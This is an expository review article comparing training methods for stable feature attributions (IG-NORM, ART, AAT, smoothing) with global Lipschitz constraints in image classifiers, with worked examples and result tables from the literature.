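# Training for robust attributions versus imposing global Lipschitz constraints

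## What makes an explanation stable, and what can training change?

A neural network that classifies images turns many thousands of pixel values into one score per class, but the scores don't show which pixels mattered. Feature attribution, a common way to address this, assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map over the picture. A clinician who sees one region of a pathology slide highlighted may decide to take the biopsy there.

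In ordinary networks these maps are fragile. An invisible change to the image may move the bright region elsewhere, even though the predicted class stays the same. Two kinds of remedy alter the network itself. One adds a term to the training loss that penalises unstable attributions. The other builds the network from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

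### Attributions, and Integrated Gradients by hand

The simplest attribution is the saliency map, the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. Its entry for feature $i$ is the rate at which $F$ rises as $x_i$ rises. But the gradient only describes how the function behaves close to the input, so it can miss a feature's effect over a larger range. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, and the saliency map gives $x$ no credit even though the output is higher than at $x=0$.

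Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies each entry by the distance that feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

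In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. IG's attributions add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the gradient entries times the distances sum to the rate at which $F$ is changing at each point of the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, the path to the input is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the path, so the first feature receives $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$. By symmetry the second feature also receives $\tfrac12$, and the two sum to $f(1,1)-f(0,0)=1$, as completeness requires. If the baseline is $(1,0)$, the first feature doesn't change along the path and receives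 0, while the second receives 1. Both attributions are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

### The attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou

Researchers already knew that tiny perturbations could flip a network's prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, asked whether a perturbation could leave the prediction alone and wreck the explanation. They wrote the attribution attack as a constrained maximisation. Given an image $x$ with attribution $I(x)$, find the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

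$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged predicted class,}$$

where $D$ measures how different two maps are and the first constraint stops any pixel from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack nudges every pixel in the direction that increases $D$, clips the result back into the allowed range and repeats this 300 times. It then keeps the most damaging image that still has its original label. One version of $D$ pushes down the scores of the $k$ pixels that began on top, another drags the map's centre of mass away, and a third concentrates attribution in a region of the attacker's choice.

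The gradient of a ReLU network is piecewise constant, so the derivative of that gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. The search therefore used a smooth approximation of ReLU, and the resulting images still worked against the original network.

They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. The deliberate attacks were far more effective. In one case, the targeted attack moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. IG was the hardest of the three attribution methods to attack, but it was not immune.

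Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when two similar inputs get different saliency maps, the cause is the network rather than the attribution method. Each map correctly reflects the network's sensitivity at its input, and that sensitivity differs between the two. Relatedly, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that if a model's output can jump under arbitrarily small input changes, any explanation that tracks the model must be unstable too. The map can still be smoothed afterwards, for example by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input, but Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, not of the model that made the prediction. Getting a stable map that also describes the deployed network requires changing the network itself, which training can do.

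### Measuring how far a map has moved

Most experiments report one or more of the following measures. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that remain in the top $k$ after the perturbation. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses it instead of the original attack's Spearman correlation because, on two of the paper's datasets, Spearman gave high values to maps that looked plainly different.

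Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between two attribution maps, treated as vectors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses a closely related measure, which scales both maps to length one and takes the distance between them, $2\sin(\alpha/2)$.

Suppose the attribution of a four-feature input changes from $(4,3,2,1)$ to $(3,4,2,1)$, and suppose that the second map is then multiplied by ten.

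| Measure | (4,3,2,1) against (3,4,2,1) | (4,3,2,1) against (30,40,20,10) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 100% | 100% |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Angular distance, $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Plain Euclidean distance | 1.4 | 49.5 |

Only the plain distance reacts when the whole map is multiplied by a positive number. The insensitivity of the others is deliberate. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure direction because software normally rescales a map before displaying it, so a user never sees its overall size. The distinction matters a good deal for what follows, because a method can shrink every gradient in a network and leave all the displayed maps as erratic as before. (All of these measures also presuppose that inputs which look alike are alike to the network, an assumption that *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) questions.)

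Training can change these numbers a lot. Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network on one photograph of a windflower, and only 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, with a Kendall correlation of 0.26. With a network trained using their attribution penalties, about 60% stayed and the correlation was close to 0.7. The photograph was chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how large the effect can be.

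### Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and curvature

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, or the smallest $K$ with $\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\|u-v\|$. It is global if the inequality covers all pairs of inputs and local if it covers only those near a given input. The function $3x$ has global constant 3. The function $x^2$ has local constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, but no finite global constant because it keeps getting steeper. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that, for a differentiable function with a single output, the constant equals the greatest length the gradient ever reaches. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits the length of the saliency map.

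For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. This is the most the layer can stretch any input. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ has spectral norm 3 because it triples the first coordinate and halves the second. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU has constant 1, so two matrices with spectral norm 3 and a ReLU between them give a bound of 9, though the true constant may be smaller.

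Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes, measured by the size of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A small step $\delta$ changes the saliency map by approximately $H\delta$. In the example $f=x_1x_2$, the Hessian is $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, with spectral norm 1, so a step of length 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.1. A linear model has no curvature, so its saliency map is the same at every input. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility they found to curvature combined with high dimension, since many tiny pixel changes can all shift the gradient in the same direction. Consistent with this, the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

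Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive an explicit bound for the simplest curved model, $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$, with one weight vector $w$ and a smooth activation $h$. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the saliency map changes by at most

$$\Big(\sup_z |h''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

With $w=(3,4)$ and a sigmoid activation, whose second derivative is at most about 0.096, the map changes by at most 2.4 times the shift in the input. Larger weights and a more sharply curved activation both raise this bound. A similar bound for IG also depends on the activation's slope.

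This model is too simple to show the map changing direction. Its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so with an increasing activation such as the sigmoid, only the map's size can change, and every measure in the table that ignores rescaling would rate it perfectly stable. The gradient can change direction when features interact. For example, the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(1,1)$ at the input $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$ at $(1,3)$.

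### Two ways to change the network

Chen and colleagues introduced training for robust attributions. During training, a search much like the attack above looks near each training image for a point that produces a large attribution of the change in loss. An extra term in the loss, called an attribution regulariser, penalises what the search finds. The architecture need not change. Later work has varied what the term penalises and applied the idea to newer models. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applies a regulariser to two sizes of vision transformer and reports much more stable attributions with a small loss of accuracy. Stability there means stability under transformations such as flipping the image, not under a hidden attack. The penalty applies only at and around the training inputs, so the evidence that it worked comes from testing the finished network.

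Global Lipschitz constraints come from research on robust predictions. The designer either limits the spectral norm of every layer or constrains each layer to be orthogonal, which sets all its singular values to one so that it preserves lengths. With suitable activations, the result is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never changes by more than its input does. This holds by construction for every input, including those unlike the training data. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested constraining a network's non-linearity as a possible defence for explanations. Chen and colleagues, whose penalty proved hard to minimise, wondered whether robust attributions might need different architectures, but neither group tested the idea.

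### Stable is not the same as right

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) treats robustness and faithfulness as separate properties. Robustness is how much an explanation changes when the input does, and faithfulness is whether it captures how the model decides. A map that is identical for every input is perfectly stable but, as *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* points out, uninformative. Real methods can come close to this. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, produces crisp maps that barely change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Sarpong and Commey count this finding among the strongest criticisms of the method.

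Training on attributions carries a similar risk. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in images, such as a coloured square that gave away the class, and penalised attributions that fell outside the object. The share of attribution on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy without a working shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points, so the maps improved much more than the model's behaviour. These penalties control where attribution falls, not how stable it is, so the result is a warning about attribution regularisers for stability but does not test them directly.

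A network's explanations can also become stable because the network no longer classifies accurately. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activations of a trained ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) with smoother ones, its measured attribution sensitivity fell from 0.61 to 0.00, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level on a ten-class dataset.

Comparing the two approaches fairly therefore requires measuring how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) each one gives up for the stability it gains. It also requires checking whether each still works in deep networks, where second derivatives become hard to optimise and the effects of layer constraints accumulate, and what each can certify. A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no perturbation below a stated size changes a stated property, so certifying that the predicted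 class is stable does not establish that the explanation is stable too.

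## How does training penalise unstable attributions, and what does it achieve?

Training for stable attributions needs a quantity that is large when an attribution is fragile and that gradient descent can reduce. Chen and colleagues built one from Integrated Gradients with two changes. They attribute the training loss $\ell$ instead of a class score, and they use the training image $x$ as the baseline instead of a black image. The vector $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ then gives each pixel's contribution to the change in loss as the image moves from $x$ to a nearby $x'$. The training objective is

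$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $N(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $s$ is a function that turns a vector of attributions into a single number. The inner maximisation searches for the neighbour with the largest attribution, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that attribution small.

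The version called IG-NORM takes $s$ to be the sum of absolute values, written $\|\cdot\|_1$. IG-SUM-NORM adds the plain sum to $\beta$ times the sum of absolute values. With $\lambda=1$ this simplifies to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big],$$

so the network also learns to classify the perturbed image correctly.

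Training alternates between two steps. The attack step holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent, the same kind of nudge-and-clip search that Ghorbani and colleagues used, to look for a neighbour $x^{\star}$ with a large inner term. For MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, the search makes 40 moves and may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient step holds $x^{\star}$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce the objective. Both steps replace the integral in IG with a sum, over 10 points in the MNIST attack step and 50 in the gradient step. Because IG already contains a gradient, differentiating it requires second derivatives, so training takes a lot of computation and, in deep networks, is unstable.

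The penalty can differ from the change a user would see in the heatmap. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, moving the input from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$ changes the displayed IG map from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to $(1,1)$, a difference of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. IG taken directly from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$ is $(0,1)$, because only the second feature moved. Both vectors sum to 1 by completeness, but they divide the total differently. The displayed map has also only doubled, so a measure that ignores scale would show no change. Whether a small penalty leads to stable heatmaps therefore needs testing.

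### Adversarial training as a special case

Adversarial training is the standard defence for predictions. It perturbs each training image so as to raise the loss and trains on the result. Nothing in it mentions explanations, yet it drops out of the attribution objective when $\lambda=1$ and $s$ is the plain sum. By completeness, the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, so

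$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x'),$$

which is exactly the adversarial training loss. The derivation also exposes a weakness. If one pixel contributes $+5$ to the change in loss and another contributes $-5$, the plain sum is 0 and adversarial training has nothing to correct. The sum of absolute values is 10, and IG-NORM penalises it.

An older method appears if the sum that approximates IG has only one term, the gradient at $x$ itself. Then $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\approx(x'-x)\odot\nabla_x\ell(x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the sum of absolute values is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, and the objective becomes

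$$\ell(x)+\lambda\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1.$$

This is an input-gradient penalty, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992. It needs no search, but it measures only the gradient's size at the training image, not how its direction changes nearby. Training can also reduce the penalty just by shrinking all the network's gradients, which leaves the displayed maps unchanged.

Chen and colleagues prove that IG-NORM with $\lambda=1$ is equivalent to adversarial training for a network with one layer and a standard loss. The worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions are positive and none cancel out when summed. The two objectives can differ only in networks with more layers.

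### What the penalties achieved

Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture in four ways on each of four datasets. They ran the attribution attack of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou against the IG maps of correctly classified test images. The attack's results varied slightly between runs on a GPU, so they ran it three times per image and kept the most damaging result. The table shows results for MNIST, where $k$ is 100, and Flower, a set of photographs of 17 flower species, where $k$ is 1,000.

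| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under prediction attack | Top-$k$ intersection | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| MNIST | IG-NORM | 98.7% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 0.28 |
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
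| Flower | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

On Flower, IG-NORM raised the top-1000 intersection from 8.1% to 64.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.3%. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the drop in accuracy means two fewer images classified correctly, and the differences in accuracy between the methods are too small to rank them.

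Adversarial training alone, with no attribution term, reached 55.9%, a gain of 48 percentage points compared with IG-NORM's 57. On MNIST it gained 16 points compared with IG-NORM's 25. By Kendall's correlation, adversarial training was slightly ahead of IG-NORM on Flower and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. IG-SUM-NORM beat adversarial training on both measures on all four datasets, which suggests that the attribution term adds something when the network also trains on perturbed images. The improvement is modest, but it may understate what the objective could achieve, because training never came close to minimising the penalty. On MNIST, training stopped with a loss of about 1 and an attribution term still between 10 and 20.

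### Making the gradient look like the image

Adversarially trained networks tend to have saliency maps that visibly resemble the input. Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, turned this side effect into the training target. Their method, ART, rests on a short theorem. Write $g(x)$ for the saliency map of the correct class. Then

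$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon.$$

The proof rewrites the change in the saliency map as $[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)]-[g(x)-x]+\delta$ and applies the triangle inequality. Images in the neighbourhood are close to one another, so if the map stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, it cannot change much.

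The bound is correct but weak. A linear model has the same saliency map everywhere, so the left side is zero, yet the right side is large unless that one map resembles every image. A version of the bound for directions is also weak. If each map lies within an angle $\theta$ of its image, two neighbouring maps can differ by about $2\theta$. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between map and image corresponds to 60 degrees, so the maps can be about 120 degrees apart. The theorem motivates the method, but experiments have to show whether it works.

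What ART minimises is also not the right side of the theorem but a loss on cosine distances, $d(u,v)=1-\cos(u,v)$:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-[\,d(g^{*}(x),x)-d(g(x),x)\,]\big)\Big)$$

$g^{*}$ is the saliency map of the highest-scoring wrong class. The loss falls when the correct class's map resembles the image more than $g^{*}$ does. If the correct class's map has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and $g^{*}$ has 0.1, the loss is 0.60; if the cosines are equal, it is 0.69. For each image, a three-step search finds a perturbation that raises $L_{\text{attr}}$, and training then updates the weights to reduce the classification loss plus $0.5\,L_{\text{attr}}$ at the perturbed image. The attribution term uses softplus, a smooth approximation, in place of ReLU; the original attribution attack also replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation.

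Singh and colleagues attacked IG maps on the CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower datasets. The table gives the average top-$k$ intersection.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 69.0% | 92.9% |
| SVHN | 60.4% | 39.7% | 61.4% |
| GTSRB | 68.7% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Flower | 38.2% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

ART does best on CIFAR-10, where it also kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training (89.8% against 87.3%). The two methods tie on Flower. Adversarial training does not always stabilise attributions. On SVHN, it lowered the top-$k$ intersection by 21 points and left Kendall's correlation about the same.

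The same publication lists IG-NORM's 64.7% on Flower beside ART's 79.8%, but the IG-NORM figure comes from Chen and colleagues' much smaller network. With ordinary training, the small network scored 8.1% and the larger one 38.2%, so a good part of the gap between IG-NORM and ART may come from the architecture.

ART also outperformed adversarial training in further tests on CIFAR-10. Its Kendall correlation was 0.65 against 0.36 under attacks that aim for a particular false map, and its top-$k$ intersection was 76% against 55% under attacks on the plain gradient. On photographs of birds, a box drawn around the bright part of ART's gradient map overlapped the true box by at least half in 83% of cases, against 50% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When the box came from class activation maps, which use the network's last convolutional features instead of the input gradient, ART scored 59% and ordinary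 training 60%. The improvement seems to be more in the input gradient, which ART trains, than in the network's ability to locate the bird.

Requiring attributions to resemble the image is also questionable when the object is dark. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out that ART pulls attribution towards bright background pixels in such images. A pixel with value zero, like most pixels in MNIST, contributes nothing to the dot product between gradient and image, so the alignment term does not determine what its gradient should be.

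### Comparing the two maps directly

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, dropped the indirect targets and wrote down a general objective:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{x}\Big\{\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon} d\big(S(\tilde x),\,S^{T}(x)\big)\Big\}$$

The designer chooses the attribution method $S$, the dissimilarity $d$, and a target map $S^{T}$, which is normally the unperturbed image's map but could be one drawn by an expert. A variant moves the classification loss inside the maximum, so the network also trains on perturbed images. The earlier methods are special cases. Setting $\lambda=0$ in the variant gives adversarial training. Using IG with baseline $x$ for $S$ and the sum of absolute differences for $d$ gives IG-NORM, and a suitable choice of $S$ and $d$ gives ART's loss.

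Their own choice, AAT, computes ordinary IG maps of the original and perturbed images from a zero baseline and penalises low Pearson correlation between them. The penalty is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 0.5 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. AAT uses Pearson correlation because it is smooth, whereas rank correlations and top-$k$ intersection change abruptly when pixels swap ranks and so provide no useful gradient. A variant, AdvAAT, also trains on the perturbed images.

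The results separate attribution stability from prediction robustness, which IG-SUM-NORM and ART had trained together. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, an ordinary network kept only 8% of its top 300 pixels when its attributions were attacked. AAT kept 91%, and its clean accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary network. But an attack on the prediction reduced AAT's accuracy to 0.02%. AdvAAT kept 61% accuracy under that attack with almost the same attribution stability, though its clean accuracy fell to 80.2%.

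An AAT network's explanations can stay stable while its predictions collapse, probably because AAT controls correlation, which ignores scale. If every attribution shrinks by 90%, the correlation stays at 1 while the score, measured from its baseline value, also drops by 90%. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' proof that, for any attribution satisfying completeness, the class score changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions, because those absolute changes can be large even when the correlation is perfect. AAT's search also considers only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. The network therefore resists attacks that alter the explanation while keeping the predicted class, but has no resistance to attacks that change the class.

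AAT's advantage over ART depended on the dataset. On MNIST its top-50 intersection was 0.76, against 0.52 for ART, which is consistent with the argument about black pixels. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.86, below the 0.93 that Singh and colleagues reported for ART, and clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 73.7%.

Ivankay and colleagues also found two reasons to distrust small differences between these scores. They trained MNIST networks using seven schemes for setting the initial weights, then attacked their saliency maps. The adversarially trained networks all had clean accuracy near 99%, but their top-50 intersection ranged from 0.11 to 0.40, while AAT's ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. The 29-point spread comes from the starting weights alone and is larger than most of the gaps between methods. The second reason is that the attack needs a smooth stand-in for the second derivative of ReLU. If the stand-in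 is too sharp or too flat, the attack gets no usable signal and fails, which makes the network look robust even if it isn't.

### Which pixels should count?

IG-NORM charges the same price for a given change at any pixel. Sarkar and colleagues objected that a change at a pixel the explanation depends on matters more than the same change in the background. Their weighted attribution change regulariser compares each pixel's attribution $A$ with its change $\Delta$ under the perturbation. If $\Delta$ has the opposite sign to $A$, the penalty is $|\Delta|$. If it has the same sign, the change reinforces the original explanation, and the penalty is only $|A\,\Delta|$. A pixel that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 thus costs 0.2, one that rises from 0.8 to 1.0 costs 0.16, and one that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 costs 0.02. (They compute $\Delta$ as IG from $x$ to $x'$ and equate it with the difference between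 the two displayed maps. As the $x_1x_2$ example showed, this is right for the total but not for each pixel.)

They combine this with a class attribution-based contrastive regulariser, which controls the shape of the maps. It converts each map into a probability distribution over pixels and measures its distance from the uniform distribution. Training increases this distance for the correct class, so that its map concentrates on few pixels, and decreases it for the strongest rival class, so that its map highlights no particular region.

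On Chen and colleagues' architectures, the two regularisers together raised top-$k$ intersection from IG-SUM-NORM's 72.5% to 81.0% on MNIST, from 72.1% to 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 66.3% to 69.5% on Flower. Training took at most 20 to 25% longer. On the larger network used by Singh and colleagues, they reached 95.5% on Flower, compared with 79.8% for ART, but clean accuracy was lower, at 90.3% compared with 93.2%. On Chen and colleagues' Flower architecture, the regularisers did nearly as well separately (68.0% and 68.4%) as together (69.5%), so there is little evidence there that both are needed. On MNIST, combining them added about three points over the better of the two.

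Rewarding concentrated maps risks producing maps that miss the object. In *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian report that networks trained with Chen and colleagues' penalty can produce maps that survive attack but are nearly black, with a few bright pixels outside the object. They argue that the penalty can drive the first and second derivatives towards zero together, which leaves little in the map to change. All ten people they asked agreed that the example maps did not follow the object. The results were different in the earlier experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this paper. When asked which map was truest to the flower, three of the ten participants chose the one from Chen and colleagues' method and none chose the one from adversarial training. Both tests were too small to settle the matter.

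Gali and colleagues measure both properties at once by multiplying the usual stability score by the map's agreement with a reference map. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowers the top-$k$ score of Chen and colleagues' method from 72.1% to 51.5%, while adversarial training stays at 46.1%. The adversarially trained network loses nothing because the reference is its own map, so agreement is perfect by definition. To improve agreement, Gali and colleagues add a term that pulls the saliency map towards the map of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. This raised the combined score from 51.5% to 55.4% and slightly improved plain stability and clean accuracy.

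### When a shifted pixel does no harm

If the bright pixels of a heatmap are at least two places apart and an attack moves each of them one place to the right, a person would see the same explanation, but the top-$k$ intersection would be zero. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that the standard measures exaggerate fragility in this way. They found that randomly raising or lowering pixel values on ImageNet images reduced the top-1000 intersection so much that it looked like an effective attack.

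Their replacement, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. With $w=1$, meaning a $3\times3$ window, attacked MNIST and Fashion-MNIST maps from ordinary networks score above 90%, compared with about 40% under top-$k$ intersection. A variant first spreads out the $k$ selected pixels so that no two share a window. For one flower photograph, the score was 14% under top-$k$ intersection and 95% with both the window and the spreading, at $w=2$.

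Some of this increase is automatic. Two unrelated sets of 100 pixels scattered over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image overlap by about 13%, but under the $3\times3$ rule roughly 70% of one set lies within one pixel of the other. Real attributions cluster, which lowers that chance level, but a LENS score of 90% is still clearly less impressive than a top-$k$ score of 90%. Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and 70% of the answers agreed with LENS rather than with top-$k$. They counted an answer for LENS if the participant found the two maps the same, found them different but both relevant, or preferred the attacked one. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-$k$, so guessing would also have favoured LENS.

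The criticism lowers the estimate of how fragile ordinary networks are, but robust training still helps. Kamath and colleagues re-scored networks trained ordinarily, adversarially and with IG-SUM-NORM on Flower and the three other datasets that Chen and colleagues had used. Both kinds of robust training gave more stable IG maps under LENS, and also under rank correlations computed after averaging each map over small windows. The room for improvement is smaller, especially on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary network already scores above 90%.

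On full ImageNet, by contrast, adversarial training of a ResNet-50 lowered top-$k$ intersection under random perturbations from 38% to 17% for the plain gradient and from 26% to 19% for IG. Under LENS with $w=3$, the gradient still got worse, from 79% to 72%, and IG changed little, from 71% to 73%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, is an exception in their results, as adversarial training raised its top-$k$ intersection from 29% to 56%. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. Under deliberate attack on Restricted ImageNet, Ivankay and colleagues found that adversarial training raised top-$k$ intersection from 8% to 81%. Whether adversarial training helps on larger datasets may therefore depend on the type of perturbation.

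*Rethinking Robustness* raises a different objection, that the usual measures largely ignore how far the model's outputs differ between the two inputs. An attack may leave the label unchanged but cut the network's confidence from 99% to 55%, in which case an accurate explanation should change too. The paper's alternative redefines which inputs count as similar, generates them with a generative adversarial network (a network trained to produce realistic images), and aims to expose faults in the attribution method rather than in the network. That aim is unsuited to judging training methods, because training changes the network, but the objection about outputs still applies to them.

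### Robust training with smoothing

In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues re-examined adversarial training and took the network's outputs into account. They measured input-side stability as the structural similarity (a measure of visual likeness) between saliency maps before and after adding random noise to the image. They measured output-side stability with Relative Output Stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's class scores, so a lower value is better. Adversarial training improved input-side stability on all three datasets but worsened output-side stability.

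Their remedy is to add a small block after the network's first convolutional or residual stage. It blurs each channel of the feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result back to the original features. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual. The blur is meant to suppress the sharp local fluctuations that make the input gradient change abruptly, so the method is related to direct penalties on curvature. The table shows results for the plain gradient. The Gini index measures how concentrated a map is on a few pixels, and ImageNette is a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes.

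| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Relative Output Stability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative Output Stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Relative Output Stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
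| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Smoothing reversed most of the output-side loss of stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and it never fully restored the stability of ordinary training. Part of the loss may come from how the ratio is calculated. Adversarial training makes the class scores less sensitive to the input, so the change in the attribution map is divided by a smaller change in the scores, which gives a larger ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

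Smoothing further improved input-side stability, most visibly on ImageNette. Output-side results depended on the choice of filter. A mean filter brought ImageNette's figure down to 2.52, better than ordinary training, but on Fashion-MNIST it made the figure for IG worse than adversarial training had. Clean accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing. These tests used random noise, so they do not show how the smoothed networks would fare against an attribution attack.

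Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision, without saying which network had produced which map. The students rated the sufficiency of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. Their ratings of trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, so nearly all of the gain in trust came from adversarial training. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, and several complained that the maps from adversarial training alone were sharp but left out parts of the object.

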